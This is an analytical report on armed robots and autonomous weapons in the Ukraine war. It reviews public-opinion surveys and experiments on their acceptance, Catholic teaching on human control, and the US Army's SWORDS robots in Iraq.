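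Some of the people who now keep a human operator in control do not expect to do so permanently. Poritskyi, whose robots fire only on command, has described his company's mission as teaching turrets to kill Russian soldiers "without human involvement". He told NV that Ukraine builds robots because it does not have enough people, and that within two or three years only robots will fight on the front line. Fedorov called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons", saying that countries that have them will be protected.

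There are also practical reasons to give drones more autonomy. Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets, and a drone that flies itself doesn't put a pilot at risk. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* argues that approving each attack requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war has undermined all three. It proposes that commanders decide in advance how much autonomy each type of weapon may have, in mapped areas and for limited periods. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* warns that without such a change, armies could keep the operator in name but send more targets than anyone can review.

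Maps could work in the empty strip between the armies, where almost anything that moves is military. They would have done little to protect the people near the petrol station, because the drone's programmers had sent it to that city. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey also argue in Asia Times that a country keeps its duties under the law of war even if its enemy uses autonomous weapons. They are right about the law, but their argument may not persuade a brigade whose drones keep failing 500 metres short of the target.

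### What is known of Russian practice

Most information about Russian weapons comes from Ukraine. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing self-targeting drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Local air defence officers told Kramer that the targets included pumps and tanks at petrol stations, as well as military recruitment centres. Russia accepts the principle of human control at the UN talks, and it could claim that these drones comply because people chose where to send them.

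Russia also uses ground robots, including the Kurier, a tracked vehicle that can carry supplies or weapons. The scale of their use is uncertain. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that claim alongside the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally, which stood at 3,213 for the whole period since 2022. The two figures cannot both be right unless they count different things.

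Some of the worst Russian attacks involve no autonomy. *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (Slugger O'Toole, 2026) relays the account that a street trader named Yuriy gave the BBC from a hospital bed. He said a Russian drone chased him through a market in Kherson on 4 August. He held up a handful of garlic to the camera to show the pilot that he sold vegetables, but the drone exploded anyway and wounded him. If his account is accurate, the pilot could see him and could have turned away, so the attack met the standard of ultimate human control. Requiring a person to make the decision does not protect civilians when that person wants to kill them.

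### The decision to fire and the power to stop

The promise that a person will make the decision to kill has held so far for armed ground robots, at least according to the people who make and use them. A person identifies the target and fires, and the gun appears to do nothing without that person. Control is easier because these robots mostly wait in one place, their targets approach slowly enough for someone to look, and satellite links have been reliable. An army that wanted to keep control could preserve those conditions, though robots that attack in groups of 28 will make that harder.

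Pilots of flying drones are losing the power to stop an attack sooner than the power to choose its target. Both armies already use terminal guidance at scale, which steers the drone through its last seconds of flight when jamming cuts the link, so the pilot can no longer call off the strike. Pilots still mostly decide what to hit, because they mark the target beforehand. But both sides are now testing drones that would make that decision too, again to get around jamming. A jammer cannot stop a drone that needs no link, though the people who launched it cannot stop it either.

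## Opinion surveys across countries, faiths and armed forces

Most of the Ukrainians who explain why they keep a person in the decision to kill build armed robots or fight beside them. Researchers have asked tens of thousands of other people similar questions, mostly civilians far from any front line. Their answers range from firm rejection to cautious approval, and much of the difference seems to come from how the question describes the weapon.

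### Six military uses in nine countries

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos began collecting the answers online in January 2026 and finished in early March. Each person rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"):

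- AI analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes.
- AI recommends safe evacuation routes during combat.
- AI controls drones that disrupt enemy communications.
- AI identifies potential targets for future air strikes.
- AI suggests options for attack during combat, based on live data.
- An AI-controlled defence system detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

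The automatic defence system, which resembles the road robot's overnight setting, received the lowest average rating in every country. In Germany the average fell from 5.33 for satellite images to 4.80 for attack suggestions and 4.15 for the automatic system. In Taiwan it fell only from 5.40 for satellite images to 5.06 for the automatic system.

The lowest average rating, 3.89 among British respondents for the automatic system, was just below 4, the midpoint of the scale from 1 to 7. All the other averages were above 4. Jungherr and colleagues write at one point that every average lies above a midpoint of 3.5, but elsewhere they acknowledge that the British average falls just short of 4. With about 770 British answers, that difference could be due to chance. British ratings varied almost as much as they would if equal numbers of people had picked each of the seven options, so the average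 does not mean that most Britons are neutral. Many must have found the system clearly appropriate and many others clearly inappropriate.

The question's wording probably made the weapon more acceptable to respondents. It described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" on a battlefield, where few people would expect civilians. Jungherr and colleagues point out that campaigners worry more about offensive weapons. The researchers expect that people's moral objections would have mattered more if the question had described one.

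None of the six uses involves a person approving a particular shot. Jungherr and colleagues classify the attack suggestions as having a human in the loop, but the wording does not specify who decides or how carefully. The survey therefore cannot show whether the public would accept the road robot's approval setting more readily than its veto setting.

In France, 28.5 percent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China. People who object to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to leave all six unrated, so the national averages probably overstate acceptance slightly. Jungherr and colleagues corrected for this in their statistical models by estimating the missing answers.

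### How the wording changes the answer

Ipsos had found much stronger opposition in late 2018, in a poll of 18,795 adults that Human Rights Watch commissioned for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Of these adults, 61 percent were against using lethal autonomous weapons in war, 22 percent were in favour and 17 percent were unsure (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of*, 2019).

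The same question had found 56 percent opposed in January 2017. In the third round, which ended in January 2021, the figure was again 61 percent, among 20,505 people in 28 countries, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports 62 percent of "nearly 19,000" people for that round, apparently because it left out people over 64.

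Seven countries took part in both the 2018 poll and the 2026 survey. The last two columns of the table are average ratings out of 7. The first is for the automatic defence system, and the second shows how strongly the same people agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

| Country | Opposed, 2018 | In favour, 2018 | Automatic defence system is appropriate, 2026 | Machines should never decide, 2026 |
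|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60% | 32% | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| France | 59% | 16% | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 72% | 14% | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 58% | 20% | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 65% | 19% | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| United Kingdom | 54% | 21% | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| United States | 52% | 24% | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | not polled | not polled | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Taiwan | not polled | not polled | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Opinion may have changed between 2018 and 2026, a period that included a large war in Europe and the spread of chatbots. Such a change cannot explain the gap between the last two columns, because the same people gave both sets of answers in the same questionnaire. Spaniards rated the automatic defence system 4.87 on average for appropriateness, and also gave an average of 5.71 to the statement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. In China both averages were 4.98.

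Several features of the wording probably contribute. "Life and death" makes people think of someone dying, while "enemy units" makes them think of a military problem. Ipsos first told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons, which suggests a reason to worry. It then contrasted the weapons with today's drones, "where humans select and attack targets", which reminded respondents that a military can use armed drones and keep them under human control. The 2026 description mentions an enemy but not the option of human control.

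The high scores in the last column may also be somewhat inflated. People tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and all three statements about lethal autonomy were worded against it.

Still, many people may sincerely believe that machines should not decide who dies and that a machine defending their own soldiers should be an exception. If so, their opinion of the road robot could depend on whether someone told them about the enemy column it stopped or the farmer it hit.

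The Ipsos polls and the 2026 averages come from questions that describe the weapon too differently for either result to disprove the other. A government that wants a ban can accurately quote the polls, and a manufacturer can accurately quote the averages. Researchers can measure the effect of particular words by randomly giving people different versions of a question.

The results differ again when people are asked about a treaty. In a 2019 poll in ten European countries, almost three in four people wanted their governments to work for an international ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019). Someone could support that effort and still want their own country to keep such weapons for as long as an enemy has them.

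### What separates supporters from opponents

Jungherr and colleagues averaged each person's six ratings and tested what predicted that average. The strongest predictor was a belief that AI is good for society, for example that it will help the economy grow and help governments plan for crises. People who scored one point higher on this belief rated the military uses 0.45 points higher, after allowing for the other factors in the model. Greater willingness to use military force came next, at 0.17 points.

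Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to people's average rating of the six uses. This makes sense, since someone who thinks a machine must never decide to kill has no particular reason to object to software that reads satellite pictures. Such opposition did lower ratings of the automatic defence system alone, though optimism about AI still had about four times as large an effect.

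Two results contradicted Jungherr and colleagues' predictions. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, and so were people with more faith in international rules. People who fear AI may want their own army to have it before an enemy does. Both results could also arise because some people choose high numbers on any scale. Most of the statements were worded in the same direction, so this habit would make unrelated beliefs appear related. It would also exaggerate the importance of optimism about AI and hide some of the effect of moral objections, although it probably could not explain all of optimism's large lead over other factors.

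Surveys differ on how age relates to support. Ipsos found in 2020–21 that opposition to autonomous lethal weapons rose from 54 percent among people under 35 to 69 percent among those aged 50 to 74. In the 2026 survey, older people were slightly more supportive of the six uses than younger people with similar attitudes. These findings can both be true because five of the six uses are not autonomous lethal weapons and the 2026 comparison holds other opinions constant.

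Nationality mattered much less than these personal attitudes. About 5 percent of the variation in support for the six uses is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country. A typical country's average is roughly 0.3 points from the overall average, while a typical person is about 1.25 points from their own country's average. A rough calculation from the published figures also gives about 5 percent for the automatic defence system alone. Individuals' views on AI, military force and the other factors account for almost half of the variation between countries.

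In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. Support differed by about 0.3 points between people who trusted Russia completely and those who did not trust it at all.

Small national differences can still matter politically, because governments respond to averages and majorities. British and Taiwanese ratings of the automatic defence system differ by more than one point, which could determine whether buying it is controversial or routine. But whether a person is British or Taiwanese predicts very little about their opinion.

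### Whether some cultures are more at ease with armed robots

"Cultural acceptability" often means only a national average. It could also refer to the reasons people in a country find persuasive, the standards of a profession such as soldiering, or the teaching of a faith. These can conflict within one country, so anyone who claims that a culture accepts armed robots needs to specify whose acceptance they mean.

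The 2018 Ipsos poll gives little support for extending to weapons the common claim that East Asians, and the Japanese in particular, are more comfortable with robots than Europeans or Americans are. South Korea was among the most hostile of the 26 countries, with 74 percent opposed and 15 percent in favour. In China 60 percent were opposed, close to the overall figure, but 32 percent were in favour, well above the overall level of support.

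Only 48 percent of people in Japan were opposed, but that is because 38 percent took neither side. Just 14 percent were in favour, the same share as in Germany. Among Japanese people who had an opinion, about 77 percent were opposed, compared with 73 percent across all the countries.

The 2026 survey fits the claim better, since Taiwan and China gave the automatic defence system its highest ratings, though Spain was only about a tenth of a point behind China. People in China and Taiwan were also the most optimistic about AI in general, which probably explains part of their support. That optimism might be cultural, or it might equally come from living in places where people expect the economy to profit from AI. Neither survey included questions about robots in homes or factories, so neither can show directly whether comfort with those robots extends to armed ones.

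Support for autonomous weapons in 2018 was highest in India (50 percent), Israel (41 percent) and Brazil (36 percent), three countries with little obvious culture in common. Living with an armed enemy does not fully explain support either. Israel and South Korea have both put remotely operated guns on a hostile border, yet Israelis were evenly split, while South Koreans were opposed by almost five to one. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, had the highest opposition, at 78 percent. The samples from India, Israel, Brazil, China and Turkey represent richer and better-connected people more than whole populations, so comparisons with those countries are approximate.

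National answers also change more than one would expect if they came from a deep cultural disposition. In France, opposition fell from 59 percent in 2018 to 47 percent in 2020 on the same question (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Of the seven countries in both surveys, the United Kingdom had one of the lowest levels of opposition in 2018 but gave the automatic defence system the lowest rating in 2026. Spain went from the second-highest opposition to the second-highest rating. Some of the movement in the United Kingdom and Spain must come from the change of question, but a strong national attitude should appear in the answers to both.

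The reasons people gave varied less than the level of opposition. Ipsos let opponents choose several reasons from a list, and 66 percent chose the statement that these weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". The share was 70 percent in the United States, 67 in China, 65 in Japan and 63 in South Korea. It was highest in France, at 85 percent, and lowest in Israel, at 50. This is some evidence that many cultures share a moral intuition, though agreeing with a reason on a list is easier than thinking of it.

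Neither the nine-country survey nor the Ipsos rounds of 2018 and 2020–21 included Ukraine or Estonia, and the Israeli figures predate the war in Gaza. Lillemäe, Talves and Wagner studied Estonia separately in *Public perception of military AI in the context of techno-optimistic society*, which Jungherr and colleagues count among the evidence that general views of AI carry over to specific uses. The absence of Ukraine matters most, because people there can compare using armed robots with sending a relative to hold the same trench, and polls taken elsewhere cannot substitute for their judgment.

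### Soldiers and veterans

Soldiers have more at stake than most of the people in these surveys, because an armed robot might take their place in a dangerous position or mistake them for the enemy. The experiments with American, Australian and Belgian cadets tested how they used a machine's advice, not whether they thought the machine should be there at all.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes a survey in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for a general audience. In the year before the Geneva talks began, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they would support autonomous weapons. A majority were opposed, across the political spectrum, and "strongly oppose" was the most common answer. Serving members of the military, veterans and their families were more opposed than other Americans. The families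 of people on active duty were more supportive than the service members themselves, perhaps because families care most that the soldier comes home.

The military result rests on very few people. About one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five service members, and probably fewer than 100 veterans. The comparison between service members and their families is therefore close to anecdote, and the comparison between veterans and civilians is only suggestive. The data are also well over a decade old. Soldiers who have since watched small drones attack infantry in Ukraine might answer differently, in either direction.

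Carpenter's survey is more useful for the reasons people wrote in their own words. She wanted to test an argument about the Martens Clause, a provision of the Hague Conventions under which states should consider the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience" when no treaty forbids a weapon. Campaigners say public opposition to autonomous weapons counts as public conscience. Critics reply that opinion is fickle and may reflect only self-interest or fears caused by hype.

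Supporters of the weapons mostly wrote about protecting American troops and national security. Very few mentioned foreign civilians, and almost nobody made one of the main ethical arguments for the weapons, that machines might commit fewer war crimes than people. Active-duty respondents did not share the hope that the weapons would save American lives.

Opponents wrote most often about humanity, conscience and civilians. One wrote, "Sometimes in war it is better to lose ground but save one's soul." Some had practical worries, such as hackers, malfunctions or a future tyrant at home, and a very small number feared a robot uprising. Many insisted that a human must stay in the loop.

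Carpenter attended the talks as a consultant to Article 36, which opposes these weapons, and classifying comments as moral required judgment. Even so, her findings strengthen the Ipsos results on reasons, because her respondents raised moral objections without being given one to select. The findings are better evidence against the claim that opposition comes from hype than against the claim that it is fickle, because a person can object on sincere moral grounds and still make an exception when the question mentions an enemy.

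### The Catholic Church

Cultural acceptance can also mean acceptance under religious teaching, which doesn't depend on majority opinion. Pope Leo XIV has spoken about these weapons repeatedly since his election in May 2025. In his message for the World Day of Peace, he called the growing delegation of life-and-death decisions to machines a "destructive betrayal" of the principles that protect every civilisation, according to Vanguard's *Pope warns over use of AI in the military* (2025). He also accused political and military leaders of using this delegation to avoid responsibility.

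On 25 May 2026 he presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter of high teaching authority that gives a more exact standard. It says that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and that the decision must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes the passage and notes that it continues the Church's long-held position.

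This is close to the first half of ultimate human control, the requirement that a person decide, and it would rule out the road robot's veto and overnight settings. The word "self-aware" sets much the same requirement as Holland Michel's "mindful", so an operator who approved trucks without looking would also fail. The word "opaque" might even exclude a careful operator who sees only a dot on a map with a label that the software cannot explain.

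On 30 October 2026, shortly before the review conference in Geneva, Leo said that AI "must be 'disarmed'" and urged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes his demand that decisions on human life and the use of force stay subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". "Oversight" is looser than "control", and a government could claim that a supervisor with a veto provides it. A short social media post probably does not revise an encyclical issued five months earlier, but diplomats who want a weaker standard could quote the post instead.

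The USCCB, the American bishops' conference, quotes Leo's argument that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience. Unlike DevDroid's worry about hitting Ukrainian soldiers, this objection would still apply if the software improved, since a machine that never misidentified anyone would still lack a conscience. The bishops distinguish autonomous weapons from drones that people control remotely, so they object to a machine making the decision and may accept armed robots under human control. The argument does not imply that people decide well, and a human pilot reportedly chased a street trader through a market in Kherson.

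Catholics' views may also differ from Church teaching. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, opposition in countries with large Catholic populations was 46 percent in Brazil, 58 in Italy, 62 in Poland and 73 in Colombia, compared with 61 percent overall. In 2026, Spaniards and Italians rated the automatic defence system higher than Germans and Britons did. Neither survey gives results by religion, so they cannot show whether practising Catholics differ from their neighbours. Both also predate the encyclical and cannot show whether Leo has changed anyone's mind.

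## Survey experiments on what changes acceptance

The Ipsos question and the one asked in 2026 differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference changed the answers. An experiment can test one difference at a time. Researchers might describe the road robot's overnight setting to 400 people and pick 200 of them at random to read an extra sentence saying that the robot hits fewer civilians than human gunners do. Since only chance decides who reads it, the two groups should otherwise be much alike in age, politics and feelings about robots. If 30 percent of those who didn't read the sentence accept the robot and 45 percent of those who did, the sentence raised acceptance by roughly 15 points.

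With groups of 200, chance could shift that figure by nearly 10 points either way, so experiments of this size detect large effects but can miss modest ones. Participants are often volunteers from an online panel, so the measured change in acceptance is more trustworthy than the level of acceptance it starts from.

### Military usefulness and foreign threat

Carpenter's poll found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Horowitz built on her poll to learn how political arguments might change those answers, as he explains in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). In a 2015 online survey, he gave Americans different descriptions of the weapons. According to a review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), support was 61 percent among people who read that the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives,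 and 41 percent among those who read that the weapons were for attack and no more effective. Because the two descriptions differed in both purpose and effectiveness, these figures don't show how much each contributed to the 20-point gap.

Support also rose when people read that other countries or violent groups were developing such weapons. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a more recent preprint, found a similar effect among 2,500 Americans, who were more supportive when told that rivals or allies were already developing the weapons. It concludes that worries about security can override opposition. That explains the effect of news about rivals better than the effect of news about allies, whose weapons don't threaten Americans. Perhaps a weapon also seems more normal once friendly countries are building it.

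The same study found that foreign competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can apparently want their country to keep up with rivals and also want a treaty, so a government cannot cite a rival's robots as proof that its voters have turned against negotiations.

The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a talk in which Horowitz said that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. The experiments support a weaker claim, because they measured support for developing the weapons, not for using them. Someone who thinks it wrong to leave a robot shooting at trucks all night may still want the army to own one as a deterrent.

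### Carpenter's objection and Horowitz's reply

Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience, the standard in the Martens Clause. Carpenter objected that Horowitz's experiment could not support any conclusion about conscience, because he had given people reasons to favour the weapons and then counted how many did. All his scenarios concerned advantages, and none had a robot malfunction or kill civilians.

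In a comment under Horowitz's reply, she compared his scenarios to the ticking time bomb, the standard case for torture, whose premise is that torture will save lives. She wrote that he had asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions". Her own survey had let respondents give their reasons in their own words.

Horowitz replied that he had tested whether context changes opinion and had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Because Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed, he said, the informative test was whether favourable information would weaken their opposition. He expected unfavourable information to increase it and agreed that somebody should check.

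He also defended including context in survey questions. Most people know little about these weapons, so their opinions depend on how governments and campaigners describe them, and he expected that influence to grow as the weapons became a bigger political issue. A question without context records a first reaction, which may not last. It also mixes opinions about autonomy with opinions about weapons, because a pacifist would object to the road robot on any setting. He doubted that following one's conscience rules out weighing costs and benefits. A person may want to protect civilians for moral reasons or because civilian deaths make a war look illegitimate.

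Horowitz is right that his experiment shows opinion can change, but he tested only favourable information, so he didn't measure how much unfavourable information lowers support. If good news about the road robot raises support by 20 points and a story about a family it killed lowers support by 30, a study that gives people only the good news will overstate the public's willingness to accept the robot. Carpenter's objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat the 61 percent as a measure of what the public would accept, though it does little to weaken the finding that people's answers depend on what they believe about the weapon.

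### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

A later American experiment looked at civilian safety instead of military advantage. For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 adults in June 2022. Participants read about a United Nations-mandated force fighting the Islamist armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could send either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the first drone's target, and a computer program would choose the second's. Participants said which drone they wanted the commander to use.

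Some participants read nothing about the drones' accuracy. Others read that data from earlier operations showed a particular risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No information | 7% |
| The same for both drones | about 13% |
| Slightly higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

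The last three figures are rough conversions from the study's odds ratios. If 7 percent choose the autonomous drone and 93 percent do not, the odds are 7/93, or 0.075. Being told the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.01, which gives 0.151, or about 13 percent. A slight advantage for the machine multiplied them by a further 10.24.

A small difference in errors changed the choice of nearly half the participants. A larger difference had no clear further effect, but each group had about 200 people, so the true change could be anywhere from a small fall to a rise of about 14 points. Roughly a third still chose the human pilot when that meant a much higher risk to civilians.

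The question probably exaggerates how far people came to accept the machine, because the strike was going ahead and they had to pick a drone. Someone who thinks both are wrong may still pick the one likely to kill fewer villagers, without accepting either. Participants also heard nobody dispute the numbers. If a real army claimed that its robot made fewer mistakes, journalists, opposing experts and perhaps survivors would challenge the claim.

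This experiment answers part of Carpenter's objection, because the information that changed people's choices was about civilian deaths, which are hardly a matter of expedience. But it was also one-sided, since no group read that the autonomous drone made more mistakes. Only 7 percent chose that drone to begin with, so support could not fall much further. Testing the effect of bad news would need a different question, such as how strongly people object.

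Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka infer that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove more reliable than human-operated ones, and that limits on the weapons may then be hard to sustain. The prediction of public support is too strong, because it rests on a forced choice in which a third of participants rejected the autonomous weapon even when it was much safer. The researchers are more careful in their advice to campaigners, suggesting that they combine the argument about the machines' mistakes with the claim that automated killing is wrong in itself, because a ban based only on mistakes would be vulnerable if the machines improved.

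### Other countries and other enemies

An experiment about Boko Haram might make autonomous weapons look more acceptable than they would be against other enemies, since few Americans sympathise with terrorists. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data so that they could not adjust their predictions to fit the results.

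Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed opinion in a similar way in all four countries, although Chinese participants were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

This makes it less likely that the earlier American result depended on the choice of enemy. It also suggests that countries with different baseline levels of support can share a concern about mistakes. However, the evidence comes from only four countries, none of which was fighting a war on its own territory.

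### When a person decides

The American experiment gives the clearest measure of how much the public values human control. When participants had no information about accuracy, 93 percent wanted a human pilot to choose the target. Part of the reason was that people expected the autonomous drone to make more errors. A separate sample of 300 Americans put the risk of misidentifying a target at around 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to choose the pilot, as did about 87 percent of those told that the risks were equal. Many people therefore value a human decision for more than its expected accuracy.

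This compares the road robot's choice setting with something close to its overnight setting. It leaves out approval and veto, the arrangements that governments and armies argue about most. People who want a human pilot might be satisfied with an operator who approves the software's proposals, or they might think that operator has no real control.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, however, cites a 2024 Japanese survey by Arai and Matsumoto to suggest that human oversight may matter less for public acceptance than researchers had assumed. The American participants saw the two drones side by side, which made the missing pilot hard to overlook. A person asked about a single weapon may not think to ask who is supervising it. If so, support for human control depends partly on whether anyone mentions that control is possible, as the wording of the Ipsos question also suggested.

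### Responsibility and dignity

Philosophers such as Sparrow object to autonomous weapons because there may be nobody to blame for a wrongful death. *Algorithmic Aversion?* tested whether people would be more willing to choose an autonomous drone if someone were accountable. One group read that the two drones carried equal risks and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. This group was no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who had read only about the equal risks.

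Many people do see a problem with accountability. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, and 55 percent said the same of moral responsibility. But those who thought so were not significantly less likely to choose the drone. The earlier experiment used a weak remedy, a single sentence about accountable officers, and could have missed an effect of several points. Still, the results give little reason to expect that having a general take the blame, as Champagne and Tonkens propose, would make an army's robots acceptable.

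The evidence on dignity is weaker because the researchers did not vary it in the experiment. A month later, they asked 836 of the same people whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated method of execution would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Those who agreed more strongly were more likely to have chosen the human pilot. This link is partly circular, since anyone who believes only humans should kill humans has already rejected the autonomous drone. It was also weaker when the autonomous drone was the safer one.

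Most people do not seem to think about this in terms of dignity. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a human and being killed by a computer program, although 41 percent thought the computer program was less ethical. When asked why, some participants wrote that humans have compassion and can choose not to fire. Campaigners might reach these people better by talking about mercy rather than dignity.

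### Moral conviction and concern with outcomes

It is tempting to divide opponents into those with moral objections, who will never change their minds, and those who worry about results, who might. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, separate two things that this division runs together: whether someone holds an attitude as a moral conviction, and whether it concerns the weapon's inherent character or its outcomes. That gives four kinds of reasoning, shown here with invented objections to the road robot:

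| | About the weapon itself | About its outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | "A machine must never decide to kill a driver." | "It is wrong to use a gun that kills more farmers." |
| No moral conviction | "I don't like the look of a gun with no gunner." | "It will break down in the mud." |

Improving the robot could remove both objections in the right-hand column, even though one of them is moral. The objection that a machine must never decide would remain even with better software.

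In two surveys of Americans, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that people opposed the weapons for different kinds of reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. These findings support both sides of the old dispute. Much of the opposition is moral, as Carpenter argued, but a moral opinion can still respond to facts, as Horowitz argued. Nearly half of the participants switched to the drone that endangered fewer villagers, and many of them may have done so for moral reasons.

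The later studies therefore show that public opinion can change for humanitarian as well as military reasons, and that a minority remains opposed even when accuracy improves greatly. These studies cannot determine which opinions the law should count as public conscience.

### Aversion to a type of weapon

People may also reject a weapon for what it is, even when it does no more harm than another. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, tested this in January 2023 with 1,046 American adults. In their scenario, Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the United States was considering a strike on a weapons factory. The experiment was a conjoint, in which researchers vary several features at once and work out the effect of each. A computer randomly set four features of every strike:

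- the target: Chinese or Russian;
- the weapon: nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional or cyber;
- the chance of success: 65 or 95 percent;
- the deaths: "some", "many" or "a massive amount".

Each participant saw ten pairs of strikes and chose one from each pair. They also rated all 20 strikes, which produced 20,920 ratings in total. The computer mixed the features independently, so the nuclear strikes described were on average no deadlier or more effective than the cyber attacks, and any gap in ratings came from the type of weapon.

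The number of deaths had the strongest effect, and the chance of success also mattered. But people also cared which weapon was used. They liked cyber attacks best, then conventional and cluster weapons, then chemical, biological and finally nuclear ones. When a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed than a non-nuclear one, 76 percent still chose the non-nuclear strike.

Respondents may have associated "some deaths" from a nuclear weapon with radiation and a wider war, and so imagined more harm than they did for other weapons described in the same words. Part of the apparent taboo could reflect guesses about consequences that the description left out.

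The six weapons did not include an autonomous one, so the study does not show where the road robot would rank. The equal-risk group in *Algorithmic Aversion?* suggests that people are also somewhat averse to autonomy itself. But most people chose the autonomous drone when it was slightly more accurate, so this aversion does not look like a firm taboo. A fair comparison would include an autonomous weapon among the six and vary the stated number of deaths.

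### Real wars and real accidents

In all these experiments, people read about hypothetical events and had only minutes to respond. They heard from no opponents and risked nothing. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed their participants again after a month, but they asked about dignity, not whether participants still preferred the safer machine.

*Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko 2025) describes an experiment that varies whether an operator or a machine makes the decision, and whether the target is presented in words or pictures. Lushenko and his colleagues ran it in the United States and Israel to see how the war in Gaza might affect opinion. As of November 2025 he had published only his predictions. Even a clear difference between the two countries would be hard to attribute to the war, because Israelis and Americans differ in other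 ways too. Surveying the same people before and during a war would give stronger evidence.

Other experiments describe accidents. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, asked Americans how much they blamed a drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians, and varied how autonomous the system was. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, a conference paper from April 2026, examines whether a greater threat changes whom people hold morally responsible for civilian deaths. Both can show how people assign blame, but a few lines about unnamed civilians don't reproduce the effect of a news report with photographs and grieving parents.

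Lushenko's earlier work gives some reason to expect a real accident to affect people more. In two studies of American drone strikes, support was highest among people who read nothing about the target's skin colour, location or sex. He infers from this that support may depend on how much the public knows about the person a strike kills. After the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, newspapers printed the victims' names. Researchers could learn more from the next such case if they had already surveyed a large group of people about autonomous weapons and could ask them the same questions within days of it and again a year later.

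## How public acceptance has affected decisions to deploy

Opinions about armed robots affect a deployment only if someone with the power to stop or change it acts on those opinions. This happened in some of five well-known decisions between 2007 and 2026. But objections that came before a decision did not necessarily cause it, because faulty equipment, party politics or money can lead to the same result.

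### Three gun robots in Iraq

In 2007 the US Army sent three armed ground robots called SWORDS to Iraq. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, had put a light machine gun on a small tracked robot that bomb disposal teams already used. A soldier used a remote control to drive the robot, aim through its cameras and fire the gun, so a person did even more than with the road robot on its choice setting. As far as is publicly known, none of the three fired at anyone in combat.

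That came from resistance inside the army and had little to do with the public. In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, a senior procurement official, told a robotics conference that the gun had moved when nobody had commanded it to. *Popular Mechanics* reported that the army had withdrawn the robots, and a story spread that one of them had turned its gun on American soldiers. The magazine later corrected its report. The robots were still in Iraq, and the unexpected movements had happened during tests, before the army certified the robot as safe. The manufacturer blamed a loose wire for one movement and a broken solder joint for another.

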